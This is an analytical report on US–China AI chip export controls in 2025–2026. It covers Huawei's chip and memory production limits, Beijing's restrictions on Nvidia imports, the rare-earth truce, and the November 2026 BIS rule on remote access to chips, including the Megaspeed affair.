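In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September SemiAnalysis estimated that it would make about 800,000. Bloomberg reported that month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output.

Part of the gap arises because the sources counted different things. SemiAnalysis included older Ascend models, while Bloomberg's 600,000 covers only the 910C. SemiAnalysis also assumed that Huawei was still using up a stock of about 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for a Huawei front company. Kessler gave only a total, so he may have left out chips built from those dies. Some reports also count dies instead of chips. Bloomberg wrote that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, which would make up to 800,000 chips if each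 held two.

Kessler cited his numbers while defending controls that his own agency enforces, and Bloomberg reported how many chips Huawei planned to make, not how many it had finished.

Even the higher estimates are small beside Nvidia's output. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's production that year would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power. He expected the share to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and raising its output faster.

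### What limits SMIC

SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced processors, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns with an older kind of machine that needs several passes instead of one. Each extra pass takes time and adds a risk of misalignment. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's AI dies worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier.

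About 80 dies of 650 square millimeters, close to the size of an Ascend die, fit on a standard wafer. If 40 percent of them work, each wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei would then need roughly 37,500 wafers to make 600,000 chips in a year, or a little over 3,000 wafers a month. At a yield of 80 percent, it would need half as many.

A large factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so making 3,000 is possible. But Huawei also needs SMIC's advanced lines for its phone processors, and other AI chip designers want them too. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Only about a fifth of the dies for its best models worked, so SMIC had to use capacity on about five dies for each one Cambricon could use.

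### The shortage of memory

Memory may be a tighter limit than processor dies. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had built up about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, before the American restrictions of December 2024 cut off the supply. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was supposed to replace that supply, and SemiAnalysis expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only another 250,000 chips.

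Even that forecast looks too optimistic. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Huawei was shipping chips with HBM under its own name but did not say who made the memory. It may have come from a small Chinese production line, from old stock or from abroad in breach of the controls, and how long the supply can last depends on which.

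The memory shortage has raised the prices of Chinese AI chips. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. The American controls are only part of the cause, because AI data centers have made memory scarce worldwide. But Huawei, unlike Nvidia, cannot sign long-term contracts with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

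In early December Huawei presented a later chip, the 960DT, and asked prospective customers to find their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. This unusual request suggests that Huawei expects to have more processors than memory, and that some customers might have sources Huawei lacks.

Huawei's researchers also plan to describe an HBM design of their own at an engineering conference in February 2027. It has a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard type. A stack's bandwidth is the width of its connection multiplied by the speed of each line:

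- HBM4: 2,048 lines × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second
- A 4,096-bit stack at half the speed: 4,096 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second

So Huawei could match HBM4 with slower memory that Chinese factories would find easier to make, but the assembly would be harder. According to Peddie, the design bonds five layers as whole wafers, so the manufacturer cannot discard bad dies before stacking them. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 percent of the stacks (0.9 to the fifth power) will have five good layers. The design also comes from a conference paper and is a long way from mass production.

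### Many weaker chips in one system

Huawei's answer to the speed of Nvidia's chips is to connect more of its own. Its CloudMatrix 384, which went on sale in 2025, links 384 of the 910C through optical cables so that they can work on one model together. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
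| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Power per quadrillion operations | 1.9 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast as an Nvidia rack, but it uses more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much power. Nvidia racks with the same total speed would draw about 240 kilowatts, roughly 320 kilowatts less than Huawei's system. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $220,000 a year, which is little compared with the price of hundreds of AI chips. China is also adding power stations quickly.

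The system does show that the early American focus on link speed was a poor guide to what China could build. Huawei used its long experience with optical networks, gained in its telecommunications business, to make up for a weaker chip. Its plans for the 950 include a system of 8,192 chips.

But linking chips does not produce more of them. If Huawei makes 600,000 of the 910C in a year, it can build about 1,560 of these systems, with no chips left for others, and their combined speed is the same as that of the chips sold separately. The approach gives a few favored developers machines big enough to train large models, but it does not increase China's total computing power, which depends on the supply of dies and memory.

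### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's chips

China raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 despite having few chips of its own. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

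Over the next few months the pressure spread from the H20 to other Nvidia products. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip for China that needed no American license. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips, at first for the models Beijing had discouraged and later for those smuggled in violation of American rules. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centers had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones.

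China also discouraged purchases of the H200. In January 2026, the same week BIS opened case-by-case review, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the chip into the country. Officials told companies to buy it only when necessary.

Beijing relaxed this policy in July. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why Chinese chips would not meet their needs, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to specify how many it wanted and that the total might stay below 200,000. If each of the ten approved buyers could have the 100,000 that James reports, the American licenses would have allowed about a million, so Beijing's total might be less than a fifth of that.

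Deliveries began in August under Chinese import licenses. Reuters put the number of H200s held in Hong Kong by early November at 600,000. In mid-July, Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). If both accounts are right, almost the whole stockpile arrived in less than four months.

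Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips than they are getting. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is more than ten times what Nvidia earned from its licensed H200 sales, although the orders will bring in little if customs officers do not admit the cards.

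### Protection, distrust or bargaining

A wish to protect the domestic industry best explains the details of the policy. AsiaOne cites a report that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference and to keep the H200s for training. Officials protecting the industry would draw the line there because Chinese chips are weakest at training. The relaxation of July 2026 also fits this explanation. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export control lawyer, told Feng that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power in the near term.

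Prices show how much protection the restrictions provide. The figures below use the 950DT's announced speed and a rough H200 price of $24,000, inferred from Nvidia's accounts. The street price includes part of the server's cost.

| | Price per chip | TPP | Price per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 at Nvidia's price | $24,000 | 15,832 | $1.50 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,000 | 8,000 | $4.60 |
| H200 on the mainland street market | $112,000 | 15,832 | $7.10 |

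If companies could import H200s freely, few would pay Huawei's price for training. With imports restricted, Huawei's card looks reasonable.

Huawei already sells everything it can make, so protection from imports does not increase its sales today. But a company that cannot get an H200 has to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and it will probably keep buying them once the software works. Investors in Chinese chip and memory factories also want assurance that customers will still be there in 2028, even if Washington allows exports of better chips.

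China's distrust of American chips is harder to separate from its wish to protect domestic chipmakers, because both lead to the same policy. The fear of sabotage is not very convincing, since officials who thought that Nvidia had hidden switches in its chips would be unlikely to let Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on them. The fear of tracking is better founded, because American lawmakers have proposed tracking the chips. The fear of being cut off is based on experience. The United States stopped H20 sales within days in April 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that the remarks prompted some of the pressure against the H20.

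Bargaining is the least supported of the three explanations. On this view, Beijing turned down the H20 to get something better, such as Blackwell chips or HBM. But when Trump allowed the more powerful H200 in December 2025, Beijing restricted that too. A government that was only holding out for a stronger chip would have let it in. Refusing chips may still have helped Beijing in the wider talks by showing that Washington could not use them as a reward. China's reported request for HBM in August 2025 also fits the aim of self-sufficiency, since HBM, unlike finished Nvidia chips, would help Huawei.

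Beijing's import policy hurts Chinese companies. Nobody is training models on the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so the policy has partly had the effect that the American controls were meant to have. Whether it benefits China overall depends on how soon the country's own factories catch up. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese suppliers to eventually provide 90 percent of the domestic market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also expected the two companies to gain share. But market share is a misleading measure of success here, because Huawei's share rises whenever customs officers turn away an Nvidia chip, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before.

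### The subsidiaries rule and the rare earths

China also has materials that American industry needs. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during an exchange of tariffs, it began to require licenses to export seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in strong magnets. Licensing delays threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, and helped bring about the deal that allowed H20 sales to China to resume.

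A second round began on September 30, 2025, when BIS published its rule on affiliates of companies on the Entity List. According to the Federal Register notice of its later suspension, the rule automatically extended the list to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Their stakes were added together, so a chip designer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another would be restricted even if it was not listed itself.

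Under the old system, a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS found it. The new rule required sellers to work out who owned each customer. But it would not have covered Honor, which Huawei sold entirely, unless BIS had also listed the buyers.

On October 9 China announced much wider controls of its own. They added five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with processing technology and some battery materials. For the first time, China's rare-earth controls also applied to goods made in other countries. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case for materials used to make advanced logic chips of the 14-nanometer generation or newer.

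China's rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, except that it depended largely on what a product contained rather than on the tools used to make it. A toolmaker such as ASML, which already had to follow American rules on sales to China, would have needed China's permission to sell to Taiwan or the United States.

China's commerce ministry blamed the United States and named the subsidiaries rule among its grievances. The rule probably affected the timing of the controls but seems not to have caused them. Officials could hardly have written such detailed controls in nine days, and the licensing system of April shows that they had been working on the idea for months.

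President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, but before it took effect, he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. According to Ganglani, Trump lowered tariffs, and China agreed to resume buying soybeans, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and pause the new rare-earth controls. BIS suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from November 10.

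The limits on AI chips stayed in force, so China did not win everything it wanted. But BIS suspended the subsidiaries rule as part of a trade deal, six weeks after justifying it on grounds of national security. The agency expected the suspension to reduce license applications by only 245 in a year. The number may be low because the rule mattered little or, more likely, because many American companies would have stopped selling to the affected customers rather than apply for licenses.

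### The truce in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had suspended the rule until November 10, 2026, when it was to take effect again automatically. Trump and Xi agreed to a two-month extension when Xi visited Washington in September, and on November 9 BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

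The truce covers only part of each side's controls:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US subsidiaries rule | suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths, from April 2025 | in force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organizations | suspended to January 10, 2027 |
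| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the American military | in force |
| Additional Chinese tariffs on American goods | 24 percent suspended, 10 percent in force |

China imposed the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use, in December 2024, the day after BIS restricted HBM. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban's suspension runs about two weeks longer than the rest of the truce. Exporters must still apply for licenses to supply the 16 American organizations on which China has suspended export controls, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

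Both sides kept adding restrictions in areas the truce did not cover. On August 5, 2026, China announced several countermeasures, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). It tightened controls on exports of drones and their parts to the United States, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and stopped American certification agencies from inspecting factories on behalf of Chinese certifiers. It also banned six American organizations from dealings with anyone in China because they had supported American sanctions over Xinjiang.

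The commerce ministry presented this as a response to the US Federal Communications Commission's restrictions on Chinese drones, routers, testing laboratories and undersea cables. It called its measures "overall restrained", which seems fair, since China left out rare earths and chips, where it could have done the most damage. In October, when the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the ministry protested and promised "all necessary measures", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), but announced none. It protested again in November at the American rule on rented computing power.

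Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen, but did not announce a longer truce. China's account of the meeting mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Despite the truce, rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, the article reported. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said Beijing now keeps its promises "step by step" so that it has something left to withhold if Washington takes a harder line.

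Under the licensing system of April 2025, Chinese officials can speed up or slow down approvals without announcing a new policy. The United States can't adjust its subsidiaries rule as quietly, because the rule is either in force or suspended. AsiaOne expects the two leaders to deal with the extension at the G20 meeting in Miami in December. If they don't, the subsidiaries rule and the wider Chinese controls could return on the same weekend in January.

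## Computing power rented abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Singapore without breaking American law. It signed a contract with a data center there, sent its code and training data over the internet, ran the work remotely and downloaded the results. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for large rentals of this kind.

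A company can easily bring a trained model home. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples in about a minute. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the company can run the model in China on whatever hardware it has.

### Why renting was lawful

The export regulations cover goods, software and technology, and BIS did not count renting out a computer as exporting one. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not count a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program or receive its code.

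A Chinese company or its subsidiary could not own the data center, because the 2023 license requirement covered such buyers. Knowingly serving weapons programs or military intelligence could also require a license. An ordinary Chinese AI company could stay within these limits by renting from an independent Malaysian operator.

Renting also had advantages over buying from smugglers. The customer paid no smuggler's markup, got a working data center with technical support, and could use chips that Nvidia could not sell in China. But it had to send its data abroad and depend on an operator that could cut it off.

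That dependence is the best argument for allowing rentals, because Washington can press an operator to stop serving a customer but cannot recall a smuggled server. The argument is strong when a company rents chips to run a model, since the service ends when the company loses access, but weak for training, because the company keeps the weights of any model it has already trained.

### How much Chinese companies rented

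Lawful rentals needed no license, so BIS had no count of them, but the press has reported some of the larger deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought for a data center in Jakarta. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan through a Japanese company, Datasection. Those 15,000 chips have about as much processing power as 34,000 H100s.

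AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that "billions of dollars' worth" of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese customers may have rented only some of those chips, but the total is still large compared with Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China, which came to less than $3.3 billion.

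Renting also makes the usual comparisons of American and Chinese computing power less reliable. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power in China includes smuggled chips but not chips that Chinese developers rent in Osaka or Jakarta.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to deal with rentals through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses when certain foreign users access controlled items over a network. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it never became law. The House passed the current bill in January 2026.

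The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November. It could still pass as part of the annual defense bill if it is one of the three export-control bills cleared for inclusion in early December.

In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration was considering restrictions on remote use, which could mean more compliance work for operators in Southeast Asia. On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was close to finishing the rule. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same day. The scandal around his resignation may have affected when the rule came out, but the administration had been planning it before then.

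### The Megaspeed affair

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a partner of Nvidia, had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. According to the newspaper, Megaspeed had begun as part of a Chinese games company and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products.

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, which was generally legal until November 2026. The more serious suspicion is that it sent the chips themselves to China without a license, which was already illegal. The evidence for this includes the 50,000 missing chips that Bloomberg reported. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still Chinese after November 2023, Nvidia's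 partners also needed licenses to sell it advanced chips, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed said on November 15, 2026, that it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not acting against Megaspeed, saying "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). He said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favored putting the company on the Entity List (Reuters, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026).

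An interagency committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it. State, Defense and Energy have regular seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee can add a company by majority vote, so State, Defense and the Treasury might have been able to outvote Commerce. Whether anyone asked for a vote is not publicly known. But BIS, part of Commerce, writes and publishes the listings, so Bessent was right that Commerce had the most control over the outcome.

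President Trump described the dispute as one between an official who wanted to be "friendly with China" and one who wanted "a blowup". He said both views were acceptable and that he had no plans to replace Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The Information alleges that his ties to her enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. If that figure is right, those sales were more than twice Nvidia's licensed H200 sales.

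Nvidia's board voted unanimously on November 23 to bring Huang back after 11 days away. The board said that information from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). An investigation was still under way (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

On the day Huang returned, BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to American export rules, and license applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the notice but did not say that any had occurred. BIS does not have to prove a violation to list a company, so the listing adds little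 to the public evidence against Megaspeed.

The affair politically weakened both Huang and the case for selling chips to China. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang and Nvidia had been key drivers of that argument and that the revelations had put it into question. But Huang's conduct has no bearing on whether sales make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The sales figures and Beijing's import restrictions are much better evidence of that.

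### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so companies must follow it while BIS collects comments and decides whether to change it. BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout the rule, as a recent executive order requires, but the rule covers the same chips as before.

The agency left its old opinions on cloud computing in place. It regulates the chips in the data center, which are subject to the EAR, and whether they need a license depends on who will use them. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the data center will give a company based in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. Subsidiaries count as Chinese if their ultimate parent is Chinese. Indirect access also counts,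 so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule simply by renting through a middleman.

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips at the threshold:

| Chip | TPP | Approximate number at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 760 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 570 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

The 330 B200s would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. INF Tech's reported deal was about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's was up to 45 times.

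A company that stayed at the limit could still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 760 H100s. Reaching 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take more than ten years at the training efficiency assumed earlier. The limit therefore restricts the training of the largest models far more than that of models like V3.

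#### Linked data centers and changes of use

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers," meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system.

Counting linked sites together suits training, because sites that can train one model together will probably count as linked. Running a model is easier to divide among separate sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have each group answer different users. Whether BIS would treat those sites as linked may depend on how the customer directs traffic between them. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as important subjects for industry comments.

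The rule also applies after the chips arrive. Suppose an operator in Japan buys 2,000 B200s for Japanese customers and later rents 400 of them to an AI company in Shanghai. Those 400 have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, so the operator needs a license for the change of use, even though the chips have not moved. Renting out 300, with a combined TPP of 10.8 million, would not require a license.

A manufacturer also cannot avoid the controls by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but not when a party knows that the chips are meant for a restricted data center.

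The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to apply to a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia, even if a Chinese company rents it. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by regulating remote access to chips.

#### Existing services

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, which gives them until February 17, 2027. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, so BIS would have only about four weeks to act on the comments before the deadline.

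An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions." That is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to one content to run its current chips until they wear out.

#### Recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies do not need a license to rent chips for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat.

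The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, and ByteDance does both. An operator can see how many chips ByteDance rents from it and how much electricity they use, but may not be able to see what the chips are computing. It would have to rely largely on the customer's word or monitor the work more closely than many customers would accept.

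#### Licenses for five countries

Separately, BIS now requires a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The country requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. According to Stan, this exclusion depends on monthly reports. The exclusion covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a license but needs one if it then rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

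BIS also formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, so a Polish or Indian company no longer needs a license, even on paper, to buy chips for its own use. The new rule covers far fewer countries than the old one but deals more directly with who uses the chips.

### What Chinese companies can still do

The rule does not ban rentals to Chinese companies. BIS will review applications under the data center requirement case by case, which leaves the outcome to officials. Combined with the earlier rules, this produces an odd set of options for a Chinese AI company:

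| Way of getting the computing power | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Import the chips from the United States into China | case-by-case review | presumption of denial |
| Put them in its own data center in Malaysia | presumption of denial | presumption of denial |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP from an independent operator | case-by-case review | case-by-case review |
| Rent less than that | no license for the rental | no license for the rental |

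Renting is therefore the only way the company can use large numbers of B200s with a reasonable chance of approval. A non-American operator in one of the five named countries would also need a license for the shipment.

Treating rentals more leniently than sales makes some sense, since an independent operator can cut the customer off and a Chinese owner would not. But officials worried about AI training have little reason to approve a large rental of Blackwell chips while refusing to sell them. If they refuse nearly all such applications, the rule will in effect ban rentals above the threshold. If they approve many, it will mostly give BIS a list of customers it did not have before.

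The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its intentions harder to judge by stating in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still has to process the applications, and the bodies that wrote the rule may want stricter decisions than the Commerce Department does.

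### The dispute over earlier deals

For many operators, the largest financial risk may be that their past rentals were illegal. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. If BIS can treat some of those deals as violations, operators and their suppliers could face penalties for business they thought was lawful.

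Operators can argue that the earlier rules did not cover rentals, citing the opinions of 2009 and 2014. They can also cite the new rule itself, since BIS would hardly have needed a new license requirement if the old ones already covered rentals. Wiley also writes that export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing this kind of access.

The government has a stronger case where renting came close to owning. If a Chinese company chose the servers, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them for their whole working life, BIS could argue that the company was the real buyer, even though a foreign operator held the title, and that the sale needed a license under the 2023 requirement. That argument would be much harder to make about a contract for a few hundred chips in a shared data center.

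The rule's legal basis is also in some doubt. An operator could argue that serving a new customer does not "transfer" a chip that has stayed in the same rack, and that the House would not have voted to give BIS power over remote access if the agency already had it. BIS can answer that the EAR have long treated a change in a controlled item's use as a transfer, and that it is regulating chips, which Congress clearly let it do. The agency's answer seems reasonable for chips devoted to one customer, but it is weaker when a cloud company moves work among thousands of shared chips from hour to hour.

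### Enforcement and the choice of countries

Koren expected the rule to affect China much more than the listing of any single company. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said it closed "dangerous export control loopholes." Both are probably right about deals as large and visible as Tencent's. A publicly traded Japanese company with a contract for thousands of chips cannot easily hide its main customer, and it needs Nvidia's goodwill to grow.

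Smaller or better disguised rentals will be harder to find. An inspector can detect smuggling by visiting the data center and discovering that the servers are missing, but an illegal rental leaves every chip where it should be. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not help either, because they would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia. Investigators would have to follow payments, ownership records and user accounts, often in countries where BIS cannot demand documents.

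The rule requires data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. A Chinese developer could still rent computing power through a Singaporean front company with a local director and a plausible business. But a customer that uses hundreds of chips for months leaves more traces than one that buys a few servers and disappears, because its engineers need support and it has to upload its data from somewhere.

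Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (December 2, 2026) questions BIS's capacity to enforce the rule, the cost of compliance and the choice of countries. The doubts about capacity are well founded, because BIS already had too few people for ordinary smuggling cases and must now also review cloud contracts.

Some of the five countries are easier to justify than others. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all appear in American smuggling indictments. Indonesia was the site of INF Tech's reported deal, but that was a rental, which the worldwide data center requirement would cover anyway. Brazil is the hardest to explain from the public record, because it does not feature in the main smuggling cases. Taiwan is not on the list, although smugglers allegedly repackaged Super Micro's servers there. Smugglers can also use a short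 list to see which countries to avoid, so BIS will have to watch for unusual orders elsewhere. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under the export rules.

The exclusion for American companies will also affect competition, because a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a license while a nearby American rival can receive the same chips at once. BIS can justify the difference by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. But American ownership does not rule out diversion. Earthmade, an American company, is at the center of one of the larger smuggling cases. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

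### The Shenzhen summit

BIS released the rule as Trump was leaving for Asia, where he was to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. AsiaOne notes that Trump had previously threatened or imposed technology restrictions before important meetings with Beijing. China's commerce ministry objected to the rule. The rule took effect on November 19, the day the two leaders met, and China's account of their talks did not mention chip controls.

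If Trump meant the rule as a bargaining chip, he did not trade it away in Shenzhen, but he still could. BIS has already suspended its subsidiaries rule as part of the trade truce, and an interim rule with an open comment period is easy to revise. A license requirement with case-by-case review is even easier to relax, because officials can approve more applications without changing the rule.

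## What the controls have changed: computing power, AI models and company revenue

American officials have said the controls are mainly meant to slow China's military use of AI, keep the American lead in the technology, and prevent China from assembling computing power on a very large scale. Each aim needs its own test, but every test is weakened by the fact that nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, or which models they would have trained, without the controls.

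The controls' military aim is the hardest to check. China's armed forces do not publish which chips they use, and a weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand, which smugglers can supply. Public evidence on computing power and AI models is much better.

### Computing power

The most recent estimate relies on customs records and China's own chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other methods give China a slightly larger share:

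| Source | What it measures | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | performance of known GPU clusters | about 75% | 15% |
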